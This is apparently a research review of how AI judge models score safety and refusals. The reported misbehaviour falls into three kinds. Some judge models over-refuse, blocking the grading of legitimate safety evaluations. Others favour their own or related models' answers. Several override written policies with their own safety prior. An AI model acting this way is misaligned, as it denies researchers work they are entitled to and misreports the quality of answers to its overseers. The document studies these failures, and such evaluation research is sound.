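Length is a less serious problem. An answer one standard deviation longer than average was 11 points more likely to win with users, 6 points with GPT-4o and 14 points with Llama. GPT-4o gives less weight to length than users do, so it should rate short answers of every kind, including refusals, more favourably. Pasch's estimates control for length, but they assume that each extra unit has the same effect, which may not hold for one-line answers. However, technical refusals are usually short too, and GPT-4o rated those no more favourably than users did.

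The choice of users probably affects the size of the gap more than length does. Pasch warns that Chatbot Arena attracts a particular population with a limited range of requests. Some users may type provocative requests to see which assistant will answer, which gives them a reason to vote against refusals. Parents choosing an assistant for their children might vote differently. A different group of users could therefore shrink the gap, but it would not change the judges' preference for ethical over technical refusals.

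The biggest gap in the evidence is the age of the judges. No published study appears to have repeated Pasch's comparison with judges from 2026. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, October 2026) reviews the known faults of judge models and cites only Pasch's work for moderation bias.

Refusals have also changed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 mostly recent models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. About 70% cited ethics or harm, 23% gave no reason and 1% cited a lack of ability. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Refusals without a reason fit neither of Pasch's categories well, so a new study would need a third. It would also need harmless requests, because harmful ones produce almost no technical refusals for comparison.

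Newer models' training could make them favour refusals more or less when they act as judges. OpenAI now trains its models to give a safe partial answer where older models would have refused. A judge trained this way might mark down flat refusals more harshly, but it might also mark down risky full answers more readily. Pasch's figures are good evidence about two judges from 2024 but weak evidence about the size of the effect today.

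### Judges can spot refusals but disagree about caution

Judges are good at recognizing refusals. *Blind Refusal* (2026), which tests whether models will help people get round unjust or absurd rules, checked its judge against two reviewers on 200 cases. The judge sorted answers into help, deflection and outright refusal, and its kappa with the reviewers was 0.89 and 0.93, compared with 0.88 between the reviewers. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) used GPT-4o and a Llama 3 model, close relatives of Pasch's judges, to label refusals, and both had a kappa above 0.89 with a human annotator on 1,540 answers. The gap in Pasch's study therefore probably arose because the judges valued refusals differently from users, not because they failed to recognize them.

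Judges are less reliable when an answer is cautious without being a refusal. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to ChatGPT and Gemini through both their websites and their developer APIs. Two human annotators and two judge models, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, then assessed which version of each answer was more "moderated", meaning more filtered or restricted. The humans found no moderation in either version for 39% of the statements. GPT-4o gave that verdict for 7% of the Gemini answers and 13% of the ChatGPT answers, while Haiku gave it for 13% of the Gemini answers and 9% of the ChatGPT answers. Agreement between the judge models and the humans on this question was at most 0.24, measured by kappa.

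The judges may have treated warnings as a sign of filtering, while the human annotators treated them as politeness. In 54% of the cases with the widest disagreement, the answer combined real information with cautionary wording. Both annotators co-wrote the paper and labelled the answers together, so their labels provide only one reference.

*Blind Refusal* found a clearer bias towards caution. Its judge reported harm more often than the two reviewers did. The judge's agreement with them, measured by kappa, was 0.56 and 0.50. Whenever the judge reported no harm, the reviewers' consensus agreed, so all of its errors against that consensus were false alarms.

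### When the judge refuses to grade

A cautious judge can refuse to grade at all. Lipphardt and colleagues had planned to use Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, so that each company whose assistant they tested would also supply a judge. Gemini blocked every attempt on safety grounds, so they used Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The same Gemini model did label answers to violent requests in the Canadian study of advice and violence. Whether a judge will grade seems to depend on the content, the wording of the task or the provider's settings.

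Newer models do this too. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested possible judges on safe and unsafe requests in ten African languages and in English translation, retrying each blocked judgment up to three times. The table shows the share of judgments that failed.

| Judge | Safe requests | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 5.2% | 36.3% |
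| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The worst judge tested failed on about 70% of unsafe requests in African languages. Testing of Claude Fable 5 as a judge was stopped because it rejected so many requests that continuing would have wasted money. Gemini blocked seven times as many unsafe judgments in African languages as in English, so comparing its scores across languages would mean comparing different sets of answers.

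A judge's refusal to score an answer can easily go unnoticed. Menezes and colleagues used a Claude model to grade Brazilian Portuguese assistants on a benchmark with six safety questions. On two of the six, the judge refused to give a score whatever the assistant answered. Anthropic's API marks such a refusal in a normal response instead of returning an error, so the software averaged the other four scores. The researchers later found the same problem in all eight of their project's earlier reports on this benchmark. They now print the number of graded answers beside every score.

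Dropping ungraded answers biases a score because they are rarely a random sample. Suppose assistants A and B each answer 100 dangerous requests, and A gives 30 harmful answers while B gives 20. The judge refuses to grade the most detailed harmful answers, 20 of A's and 5 of B's, and labels the rest correctly.

| Assistant | True harmful-answer rate | Rate after dropping ungraded answers | Possible range |
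|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10 of 80, or 12.5% | 10% to 30% |
| B | 20% | 15 of 95, or 15.8% | 15% to 20% |

A looks safer because its worst answers went ungraded. The last column shows the range from counting all ungraded answers as harmless to counting them all as harmful. The ranges overlap, so we can't tell from these grades which assistant is safer. Each range is as wide as the share of ungraded answers, so Gemini's 36% failure rate would give a range of 36 percentage points.

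If the judge refuses to score an answer because of the request, as in the Brazilian case, the same items are missing for every assistant. The comparison stays fair on the remaining questions, but those are probably the milder ones, and the score leaves out the subjects that a safety test most needs to cover.

*JudgeSense* (2026), which tests how sensitive judges are to prompt wording, reports the same kind of range for this reason. One judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another declined none. It also found that rewording a prompt can change whether a judge answers, so an evaluator who compares two prompts only on the answered items may be comparing different sets of items.

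A judge's refusal to grade is weaker evidence about its values than it seems. Menezes and colleagues attribute their case to a safety layer in the API, which may act separately from the model's own view of the answer. Without that layer, the judge might have given a low score to an answer that refused the user. Running an open-weight judge locally avoids the provider's filter, although the model itself could still decline to grade.

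### Judges that are too lenient about harm

Many judges miss harmful answers, so safety training does not simply make them cautious. Two of Gao's three small general judges missed most harmful answers, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* concludes that judges are generally poor at spotting safety problems in advice on regulated subjects such as finance.

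Stronger judges can also lean towards leniency. *Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) compared two judges with two expert annotators on 400 answers. GPT-4.1 missed harm in 6.0% of cases and wrongly flagged 1.5%, while Qwen2.5-72B missed 1.5% and wrongly flagged 3.0%. GPT-4.1 mostly missed subtle harm, such as misinformation in a persuasive style. The two judges did about equally well on openly harmful instructions.

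Models built specifically to detect harm make similar mistakes. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for safety judges, includes a request to translate a French sentence saying that smoking is one of life's pleasures and that talk of its dangers only causes panic. The assistant translated it faithfully, without a warning. The reference label was "unsafe". MD-Judge also rated the answer unsafe, but YuFeng-XGuard rated it safe. Many people would too, since a translator is not usually responsible for the opinions in a text. Whether YuFeng-XGuard's rating counts as a miss depends on the benchmark's policy, which holds the assistant responsible for repeating a harmful claim without correcting it.

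These results are compatible with Pasch's. The judges in Pasch's study chose the better of two answers, whereas GPT-4.1 had to decide whether a single answer was unethical. A judge can prefer an open refusal to an open attempt at harm and still fail to recognize harm in a smooth, persuasive paragraph. In the threshold model, a judge may place refusals at the safe end of the scale and still have a high threshold for flagging other answers.

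The people in the two comparisons also had different aims, as Arena users were asking for answers and the annotators were looking for harm. A judge whose standards fall between theirs will look too cautious next to Arena users and too lenient next to the annotators, so whether judges favour caution depends on which group they are compared with.

### Are the users or the judges right?

Pasch deliberately takes no position on whether users or judges are right about refusals. Most research on judges treats human preference as the standard, which would make moderation bias an error by definition. But these users made the requests themselves, so they have a stake in whether the model complies.

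If someone asks for a convincing email that will trick pensioners into revealing their bank details, that person will probably vote for an assistant that writes it over one that refuses. A preference vote measures how well an answer serves the person asking and leaves out harm to others, so a judge that takes the pensioners into account should rate the refusal higher than the user does. Pasch makes a related point that a refusal may be right for children, other vulnerable users and companies with legal duties, even if the user finds it annoying.

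Users also have good reason to object to some refusals. Many requests that sound dangerous are harmless, and refusing them protects nobody. It leaves the user without an answer and may also imply that they did something wrong. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people found brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than replies that gave safe general information or suggested an alternative. They also warn that refusals that condemn the request may make people feel ashamed in sensitive situations, such as a conversation about self-harm. *Blind Refusal* adds that refusing may itself be unethical when the rule the user wants to get round is unjust.

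Resolving the dispute requires knowing how often the competing answer was harmful, which Pasch's study didn't measure. Suppose an ideal judge prefers a refusal to a harmful answer, prefers a harmless answer to a refusal, and declares a tie when both assistants refuse. If the competing answer was harmful in 40% of the pairs, ethical refusals should win 40% of the time, and even GPT-4o's 31% would be too low. If it was harmful in 10%, the users' 8% would be about right, and GPT-4o's 31% would be far too high. Arena users ask about all sorts of things, so either figure is possible.

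Researchers could test this fairly simply. People with no stake in the answers would sort the requests into harmful and harmless ones under a written policy, and researchers would then repeat the comparison for each group. If the judges were more lenient than users only on harmful requests, their leniency would reflect a reasonable concern for third parties. If they were equally lenient on harmless requests, they would be rewarding the language of safety even when no one was at risk, which would be a mistake under almost any policy.

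Even a judge that is right on average can cause problems when developers use it for training. Pasch warns of the same loop between training and testing that Chehbouni and colleagues describe, which here would teach assistants to refuse more. Some developers instead train assistants to refuse less. On harmless requests, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages a reward from a model that scores helpfulness with one from GPT-5-mini, which judges only whether the answer is a refusal. Because the researchers already know that the requests are harmless, GPT-5-mini's standard for when to refuse hardly matters.

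### The effect on helpfulness and over-refusal scores

On ordinary conversations, moderation bias barely affects a helpfulness score. Ethical refusals made up about 2.6% of the answers in Pasch's data. Users penalised them by 32 points and GPT-4o by 12, and this 20-point difference changes the overall win rate by only about half a percentage point. The same calculation gives 2 points for an assistant that refuses 10% of requests and 10 points for one that refuses half, as it might on a test full of sensitive questions.

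This is enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose assistant P refuses 30% of requests on ethical grounds and assistant Q refuses none, but P writes better and would otherwise have a win rate 5 points higher than Q's against a common set of opponents. The users' penalty lowers P's win rate by 9.6 points, leaving it 4.6 points behind Q. GPT-4o's penalty lowers it by only 3.6 points, leaving P 1.4 points ahead. Llama's penalty lowers it by 6.9 points, leaving P 1.9 points behind. These figures assume that Pasch's penalties apply unchanged to another set of requests, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

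Over-refusal rates depend less on the judge's safety policy, because the judge usually has to decide only whether the assistant declined, and judges and people agree well on that. But judges can still be stricter or looser about deflections and partial answers. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests assistants on requests that would shift power from one party to another, compared its judge, a DeepSeek model, with an independent one on 2,880 answers. They disagreed on only 151, but only the DeepSeek model counted 133 of these as refusals. Using the other judge would therefore have lowered the overall refusal rate by at least 4 percentage points. Random errors would have cancelled out, so the two judges probably define refusal differently.

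The judge's own policy matters more when the prompt asks whether a refusal was justified. Azime and colleagues' rubric separates an "appropriate refusal" from an "unjustified refusal", so the judge has to decide which requests should have been refused. This label is more informative than a plain yes or no, but a judge that is lenient towards ethical refusals would tend to call more of them appropriate. Human reviewers who checked samples in three languages agreed with at least 87% of the labels, but they were reviewing labels the judge had already assigned, which usually produces higher agreement than labelling from scratch.

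Safety scores also favour refusals even when the judge labels every answer correctly, because a refusal almost always counts as safe. Menezes and colleagues trained a Brazilian assistant, and in a small test one early version refused all 16 harmful requests and 50% of the 34 acceptable ones. The version they chose refused 93.8% of the harmful requests and 11.8% of the acceptable ones. A harmful-answer rate alone would have favoured the early version. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, 77.7% of the safe answers that Qwen3.5-397B gave on sexual and vulgar content contained refusal phrases, so its safety score on that subject mostly reflects refusals.

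Incoherent answers can also be scored as safe. Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with dangerous requests in African languages only because their answers were confused, irrelevant or in the wrong language. A judge asked only whether an answer is harmful would pass these, and the assistant would look careful when it had failed to write the language. The study's rubric therefore has a separate label for answers that are harmless by accident.

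Refusals can also hide unequal treatment in tests for social bias. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) examined how several instruments rate refusals for bias. Two Gemma judges flagged most answers, whether or not they were refusals. Mistral and Llama did distinguish between answers, and they mostly rated refusals as unbiased. Mistral flagged 2% of refusals on one kind of content and none on the other, while Llama flagged 14% and 9%. When the researchers included refusals, Bias-Lexicon, a word-list measure, showed less bias against the group whose requests the assistant refused more often. Each judge saw only one answer at a time, so it could not detect that the assistant was refusing one group more often than another.

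## Do judges favour models from their own developer?

Many judges rate their own answers, and those of related models, higher than people or other judges do. The gap is often a few percentage points, but in a recent medical test one judge ranked its own answers about three places higher out of eight than other judges did. Some judges show no such tendency, and at least one rates itself lower. Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests of general helpfulness, medicine and coding. Favouritism is harder to identify in safety tests, because models from one developer usually learn the same safety policy, and a judge that applies that policy can appear to favour related models.

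A judge shows self-preference when it scores its own answers higher than their quality warrants, and family preference when it does the same for other models from its developer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, describes a conflict of interest when a model grades safety-filtered versions of itself or of a closely related model.

### A high score for one's own answers may be deserved

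A judge that prefers its own answers in 60% of comparisons may be biased, or its answers may be better. Bias can also go unnoticed, because a biased judge that writes poor answers can give itself average marks. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both problems with a simulated judge. The judge's score is 0.8 times an answer's true quality, plus 0.25 if it wrote the answer. The table applies that rule to three cases.

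| Quality of its own answer | Quality of the rival answer | Score for its own | Score for the rival | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

The bias is 0.25 in every row, but the raw gap ranges from almost zero to twice the bias. Researchers have found three ways to control for quality in the comparison.

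### Regression against human scores

Spiliopoulou and colleagues, who worked at Amazon Web Services, fit this equation to a judge's scores:

judge's score = judge's leniency + sensitivity × human score + self-bias + family bias + criterion effect + error

Leniency is a judge's tendency to score every model generously, and sensitivity is how closely its scores follow the human ones. The self-bias term applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family term only when another model from the same family did. If people rate two answers equally and the judge consistently scores its own higher, the difference counts as self-bias.

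Nine models from four developers answered 596 prompts, and three trained people rated each answer on criteria such as helpfulness and factual correctness. The same nine models then rated all the answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B was biased against its own answers. Llama's bias came largely from its ratings of faithfulness, which is whether an answer sticks to its source. The human raters saw little difference between the models on faithfulness, but Llama gave its own answers especially low ratings. The Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own developer, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

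The biases were small, but so were the differences between the models. Most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about 0.02, roughly the size of the self-bias. Using one of them as the judge could therefore determine which scored higher.

The method depends on accurate human scores. Across all criteria, the raters' agreement beyond chance was low (alpha 0.28), although all three gave the same rating 81% of the time. If the human scores measure quality imperfectly, the regression can mistake some real differences in quality for self-bias. Reassuringly, the results were similar when ratings from other models replaced the human ones. But the researchers left out potentially harmful requests, so their estimates don't directly measure self-bias in safety scores.

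### The gap to a gold judgment

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) have two models answer the same instructions, and each model then judges which answer is better. Self-preference is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus their win rate in the "gold judgment". The gold judgment, which replaces human scores, is the combined verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of which the study tested for self-preference.

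In one comparison of answers from Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, the gold judgment gave Qwen a win rate of 54.5% and Llama 45.5%. Qwen slightly underrated itself, giving its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, while Llama gave itself 50.0%, which was 4.5 points too high. Someone who compared the two models' judgments without the gold judgment might suspect Qwen of favouring itself, because it rated its own answers higher than Llama did.

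Chen and colleagues report that larger models favour themselves less. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the excess was 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. Much of that fall may come from better judging rather than less favouritism. If a tiny model's answers deserved to win 8% of the time but it picked winners at random, it would give itself 50% of the wins and appear to favour itself by 42 points.

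A self-preference of two or three points is also hard to trust, because it is no larger than the error in the gold judgment. When people checked 100 comparisons between two Llama models, they agreed with the gold judgment on 74, and their win rate for the larger model was 63%, compared with 66% under the gold judgment.

### Keeping the answer and changing the judge

The remaining method needs no human or gold score for each answer. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) test whether a model family's answers score higher with a judge from that family than with judges from other families. The judges score the same answers, so answer quality cancels out. No judge scores its own output, so the comparison measures only family preference.

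Four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) supplied both the answers and the judges. Each judge compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments. The last two columns of the table give the corrected measure and the naive one, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others.

| Family | Win rate with its own family's judge | Average win rate with the other judges | Corrected preference (points) | Naive preference (points) |
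|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

The naive measure makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look neutral because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. When the answers are held fixed, Qwen and Yi favour their own families equally. The average preference for a judge's own family is 6.7 points across the four families. Part of this arises because the other judges also favour their own families, and so give less support to the family being measured. If all four judges favoured their own families equally, each would be adding about 5 points to its own.

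The result also held when Awuni and colleagues controlled for blind human verdicts on a subset of the comparisons. But 55.4% of the panel's verdicts switched to a different winner when the order of the answers changed, as did 78.8% of Gemma's. The researchers counted those cases as ties, which removes the effect of order but can also hide a real preference. The prompts were general requests in English, and all the models were older open-weight ones.

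Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, applied the same idea to self-preference in newer models. Eight models answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked at work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, without seeing which model wrote them, and scored them from 0 to 5 on five criteria. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The table shows four of the eight judges.

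| Judge | Places higher than the other judges put the same answer | Score compared with the other judges' (0 to 5 scale) | Share of rival answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

These figures imply that GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while the other judges ranked them about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 looks much less biased, but the other judges already ranked its answers about second. It could raise them by only one place, and it almost always did. The figures are therefore a poor guide to which judge is most biased. Blinded review by doctors is still incomplete, so it is also unclear whose rankings are closer to expert opinion.

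GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did but ranked them much higher, because it is strict with every model. The same thing can happen with harmful-answer rates. Suppose judge X flags 20% of answers from its own developer's assistant and 35% from a rival's, while the rival's judge, Y, flags 10% and 15%. X seems strict with its own developer's assistant, flagging its answers twice as often as Y does. But X rates that assistant 15 points safer than the rival, and Y rates it only 5 points safer. The 10-point difference is the family preference, although two judges alone can't show which of them it comes from.

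### Style, familiarity and shared blind spots

Self-preference doesn't seem to depend on judges knowing who wrote each answer. When Ansari and colleagues labelled each answer with its author, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Removing the scoring criteria hardly changed it either. The preference must therefore come from something in the answers themselves.

One possible explanation is that judges favour familiar wording. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge, word by word, and found that text from the judge's own family was about twice as predictable as text from other families. Adding predictability to their statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes the preference, since a common cause might make an answer both more predictable to a judge and more highly rated by it.

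Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style. Self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B model. It also fell after the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same conversations, from 10.5 points to 2.1 for Llama and from 2.1 to 1.1 for Qwen. Models that learn from the same examples probably write and judge more alike.

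Style can't be the whole explanation, because judges also favour themselves on criteria that a program can check. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models whether pieces of code passed particular tests. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code 20 times as often as it passed failing code from unrelated models. It was also the most accurate judge, right on 97% of verdicts, so the ratio is probably between a low error rate and a very low one. When the researchers grouped the cases by difficulty, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest.

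A shared blind spot would explain this result well. A model that misses a bug when it writes a program may miss the same bug when it grades the program. In safety, a model that doesn't know that two medicines interact dangerously could recommend them together and then, as judge, pass the answer. Neither a written policy nor a change of style would fix this gap in knowledge.

Pombal and colleagues also tested medical conversations from HealthBench, where the criteria involve more judgment. After they corrected for each judge's strictness, GPT-5 gave itself between 4 and 5 extra points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. Llama 4 Maverick overrated itself less often than it overrated unrelated models, even though it had favoured itself on code. The reference was a majority vote of five judges from five families, all among the 12 models tested, so these figures may understate the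 bias.

Self-preference on HealthBench was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for criteria about accuracy. Whether to send someone to hospital is partly a question of safety policy, so a judge's own standards could contribute to its self-preference on the referral criteria.

### A shared safety policy can look like favouritism

Suppose developer X allows general overviews of how a cyberattack works but requires a warning with any medical advice. Developer Y forbids the overviews and doesn't require the warning. Each developer's assistant receives 100 requests, including 10 about cyberattacks and 10 about medicine, and follows its developer's policy perfectly. Nobody disputes the other 80 answers.

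Judge X flags only assistant Y's 10 medical answers, for lacking a warning, and judge Y flags only assistant X's 10 overviews. Each judge therefore gives its own developer's assistant a harmful-answer rate of 0% and the rival a rate of 10%. The two judges are equally strict overall, so adjusting for strictness does not change these rates. Comparing the two judges' verdicts on the same answers would show a family preference of 10 points for both, although neither judge has made a mistake under its own policy or responded to either assistant's style.

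The other two methods have the same problem. The regression treats human scores as the standard, so when the raters' policy differs from the developer's, the difference can end up in the family term. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, since their model assumes that people and judges share any other biases, such as a preference for long answers. A gold judgment from three models reflects the policies of those models' developers. All three methods separate favouritism from quality, but on borderline answers the policies differ on what counts as quality.

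In the threshold model, a judge and other models from its developer have learned the same threshold for what is acceptable, so the judge tends to rate those models' answers as acceptable. Whether this is a bias depends on the purpose of the score. If a company has adopted developer X's policy, judge X's labels are correct. If a regulator wants to compare the two assistants under a neutral standard, judge X unfairly favours developer X's assistant.

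### An experiment that would separate policy from style

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could vary the policy an answer follows and its style independently. For each request on which the policies of developers X and Y differ, they would prepare one answer that only X's policy allows and one that only Y's policy allows. They would then write each answer in both assistants' styles and have both judges label all four versions. The table shows what the simplest form of each explanation predicts for judge X.

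| Version of the answer | If judge X applies its policy | If judge X favours a familiar style |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed by X's policy, in X's style | Pass | Pass |
| Allowed by X's policy, in Y's style | Pass | Flag |
| Allowed by Y's policy, in X's style | Flag | Pass |
| Allowed by Y's policy, in Y's style | Flag | Flag |

Real results would be a mixture, and the share of labels that changed with each factor would show how much that factor matters. Only the middle two rows distinguish the two explanations, which predict the same labels in the first and last rows. In ordinary test data, almost every answer from X's assistant belongs in the first row and almost every answer from Y's in the last.

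The rewriting would be harder than in Chen and colleagues' study, because some features of an answer are matters of both style and policy. Advice to see a doctor affects the tone, but a policy may also require it. Chen and colleagues compared numerical representations of the texts to check that their rewritten answers had kept the meaning. This check could easily miss one deleted warning, even if that warning decides the safety label, so people would have to check the four versions against both policies.

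An easier test would use only requests on which the developers' policies agree, such as requests for working instructions for a bomb. If judges still favoured models from their own developer on these requests, a difference in policy could not be the cause. The test would not show whether the cause was style or a shared blind spot.

None of the studies above ran either test on safety labels. The coding results show that judges can favour their own output even when no policy is in dispute, so a shared policy is unlikely to explain all of the favouritism, but how much it explains for borderline answers is unknown.

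### What safety tests have found so far

The few safety benchmarks that have looked for family preference have found little, but their checks were weak. *MHSafeEval* used GPT-4o-mini to label mental-health answers as harmful or harmless, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite relabel them. The two judges agreed on 60.3% of answers from GPT-3.5 and 61.9% of answers from Gemini 2.5. *MHSafeEval* argues that self-preference would have produced higher agreement on answers from OpenAI's models. Lower agreement seems at least as likely, since a judge that excused its own family's answers would disagree with an outside judge about them. Agreement rates also don't show which judge was more lenient. Detecting favouritism would require each judge's harmful-answer rate for each family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, compared failure rates in this way and found no strong family pattern.

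*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025), however, found that several small open-weight models misjudged whether answers from their own family were refusals. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly all of their own family's answers to harmful requests as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 labelled as non-refusals. An evaluator who relied on these judges would have overestimated the assistants' safety. The study checked its judges against human labels on only 10 prompts, although those covered answers from 20 systems. A judge that labels almost everything a refusal would make the same mistake about other families, so the cause may be poor judging rather than favouritism.

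### The case for a developer's own judge

Judges from the same developer can still be useful. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) deliberately uses them to audit whether models follow the rules their developers publish for how they should behave. It proposes as a minimum standard that a developer's model should follow the developer's own rules according to the developer's own judge, and calls this three-way consistency between the rules, the answers and the judge.

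A poor score from a developer's own judge is harder to dismiss than one from an outside judge, because the developer can't easily claim that its own model misunderstood its policy. Any preference for models from the same developer would also raise the score, so a poor score is a strong sign that something is wrong.

The audit split each company's document into statements and used 20 test questions for each one. A judge from the tested model's own developer read the statement, with examples of good and bad answers, and decided whether the model's answer complied. Anthropic's models followed its rules in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%. These scores were close to the averages from three judges, one from each company, so judges from the model's own developer don't seem to have inflated them much.

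A failing score doesn't show whether the assistant broke the rule, the judge misapplied it, or the rule doesn't express what the company wanted. In each case, the developer has to fix the problem. For example, OpenAI's rule on imminent harm tells the assistant to give a disclaimer and generic advice in dangerous situations. Judges failed answers that explained how to perform CPR, although CPR could have saved the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule and the judges' narrow reading of it.

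A passing score is much weaker evidence. The judge and the assistant may both interpret a vague rule leniently or miss the same problems, and the rule itself may be lax. A company could also raise its score by publishing easier rules. Passing shows that a developer's products are consistent with each other, but they could all be wrong about what is harmful.

The scores are also a poor basis for ranking companies, because each company was tested on a different set of statements, with 46 from OpenAI's document, 49 from Anthropic's and 23 from Google's. Google's rules came from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, an earlier research assistant, and Google's newer Gemini models may never have been trained to follow them. GPT-4.1 wrote all the test questions, and the process that selected them used GPT-4.1's answers, which may have made the questions harder for OpenAI's models than for the others.

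## Does a written policy override the judge's own?

Putting a policy in the prompt changes a judge's labels, but often by less than the policy requires. In the most direct test, 13 judges made at most a third of the label changes that new safety definitions required. Judges respond much more strongly when a prompt makes the whole policy stricter or more lenient, and sometimes their labels shift more than people's do. Judges often interpret the same long policy differently when applying it to the same answer.

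### Changing the definition and counting the labels

Alloula and colleagues tested ten general models, ranging from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Cohere's small Tiny Aya, and three safety classifiers: Llama Guard 4, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Each judge labelled every item under five random seeds.

The researchers used three datasets. MultilingualPrompts contains 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, and its safe requests closely resemble unsafe ones. NovelPrompts contains 194 English requests that make sense only to someone who knows slang or events from after July 2025. The third is a sample of 1,000 answers from Sorry-Bench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, and an answer counts as unsafe if it complies with the request.

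The original policy covers misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. For most of these subjects, neutral information has low severity and counts as safe, while content that promotes the harm has high severity and counts as unsafe. Annotators had recorded each item's subject and severity separately, so the researchers could determine the correct labels under a different policy without relabelling the data. The table shows their policy changes and the results on MultilingualPrompts and a set of texts about sport.

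| Policy in the prompt | What counts as unsafe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | The judge decides | Accuracy within 0.02 of the score with the original policy |
| Mixed variant | Any sexual content, but nothing about self-harm | About 5% of labels changed, on average across both variants, where over 15% should have |
| Strict variant | Any mention of the five subjects, even neutral information | As above |
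| Ball sports | Only a mention of a ball sport | Most judges above 95% accuracy on the sports texts |

Alloula and colleagues measure steerability as a simple share:

steerability = items with a different label under the new policy / all items

Steerability is the share of labels a judge changes when the policy changes, and its target is the share of human reference labels that change. If a new policy reverses the correct label for 150 of 1,000 requests and the judge changes 50 labels, its steerability is 5% and the target is 15%. Accuracy fell by up to 0.15 under the altered policies.

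The deliberately absurd ball-sports rule tested whether judges could apply an unfamiliar rule unrelated to their safety training. Of 240 test texts, 100 were about ball sports, 40 about other sports and 100 about subjects such as photosynthesis. Most judges did very well, but Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron did much worse.

The researchers then applied the same rule to MultilingualPrompts. None of those requests mentions a sport, so the correct label was always "safe", even for requests that were harmful under the original policy. Most judges gave that label throughout, but the Claude models got 15% to 35% of the items wrong. Of the 779 requests, 310 were unsafe under the original policy. If all the Claude errors fell on those 310, the models flagged about 38% to 88% of them despite being told that only ball sports mattered.

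In a final experiment, the researchers removed the idea of safety from the task. Judges sorted requests into "Category A" and "Category B" under the same rules, and the prompt never used the words "safe" or "unsafe". This made almost no difference to the judges' scores with the original policy, but with the altered policies they changed more than twice as many labels as before, though still fewer than the policies required.

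### From unchanged labels to a safety prior

Alloula and colleagues conclude that judges rely mainly on a safety prior. The main evidence is the results with altered policies, since equal accuracy with and without a definition could mean that the original policy matched the judges' training.

For most judges, the ball-sports test makes it unlikely that they failed because they can't apply any new rule. The A/B test is stronger evidence, because the judges saw the same requests and equivalent rules, and the main difference was whether the prompt presented the task as a safety decision. If they had misunderstood the rules, renaming the classes should not have helped so much.

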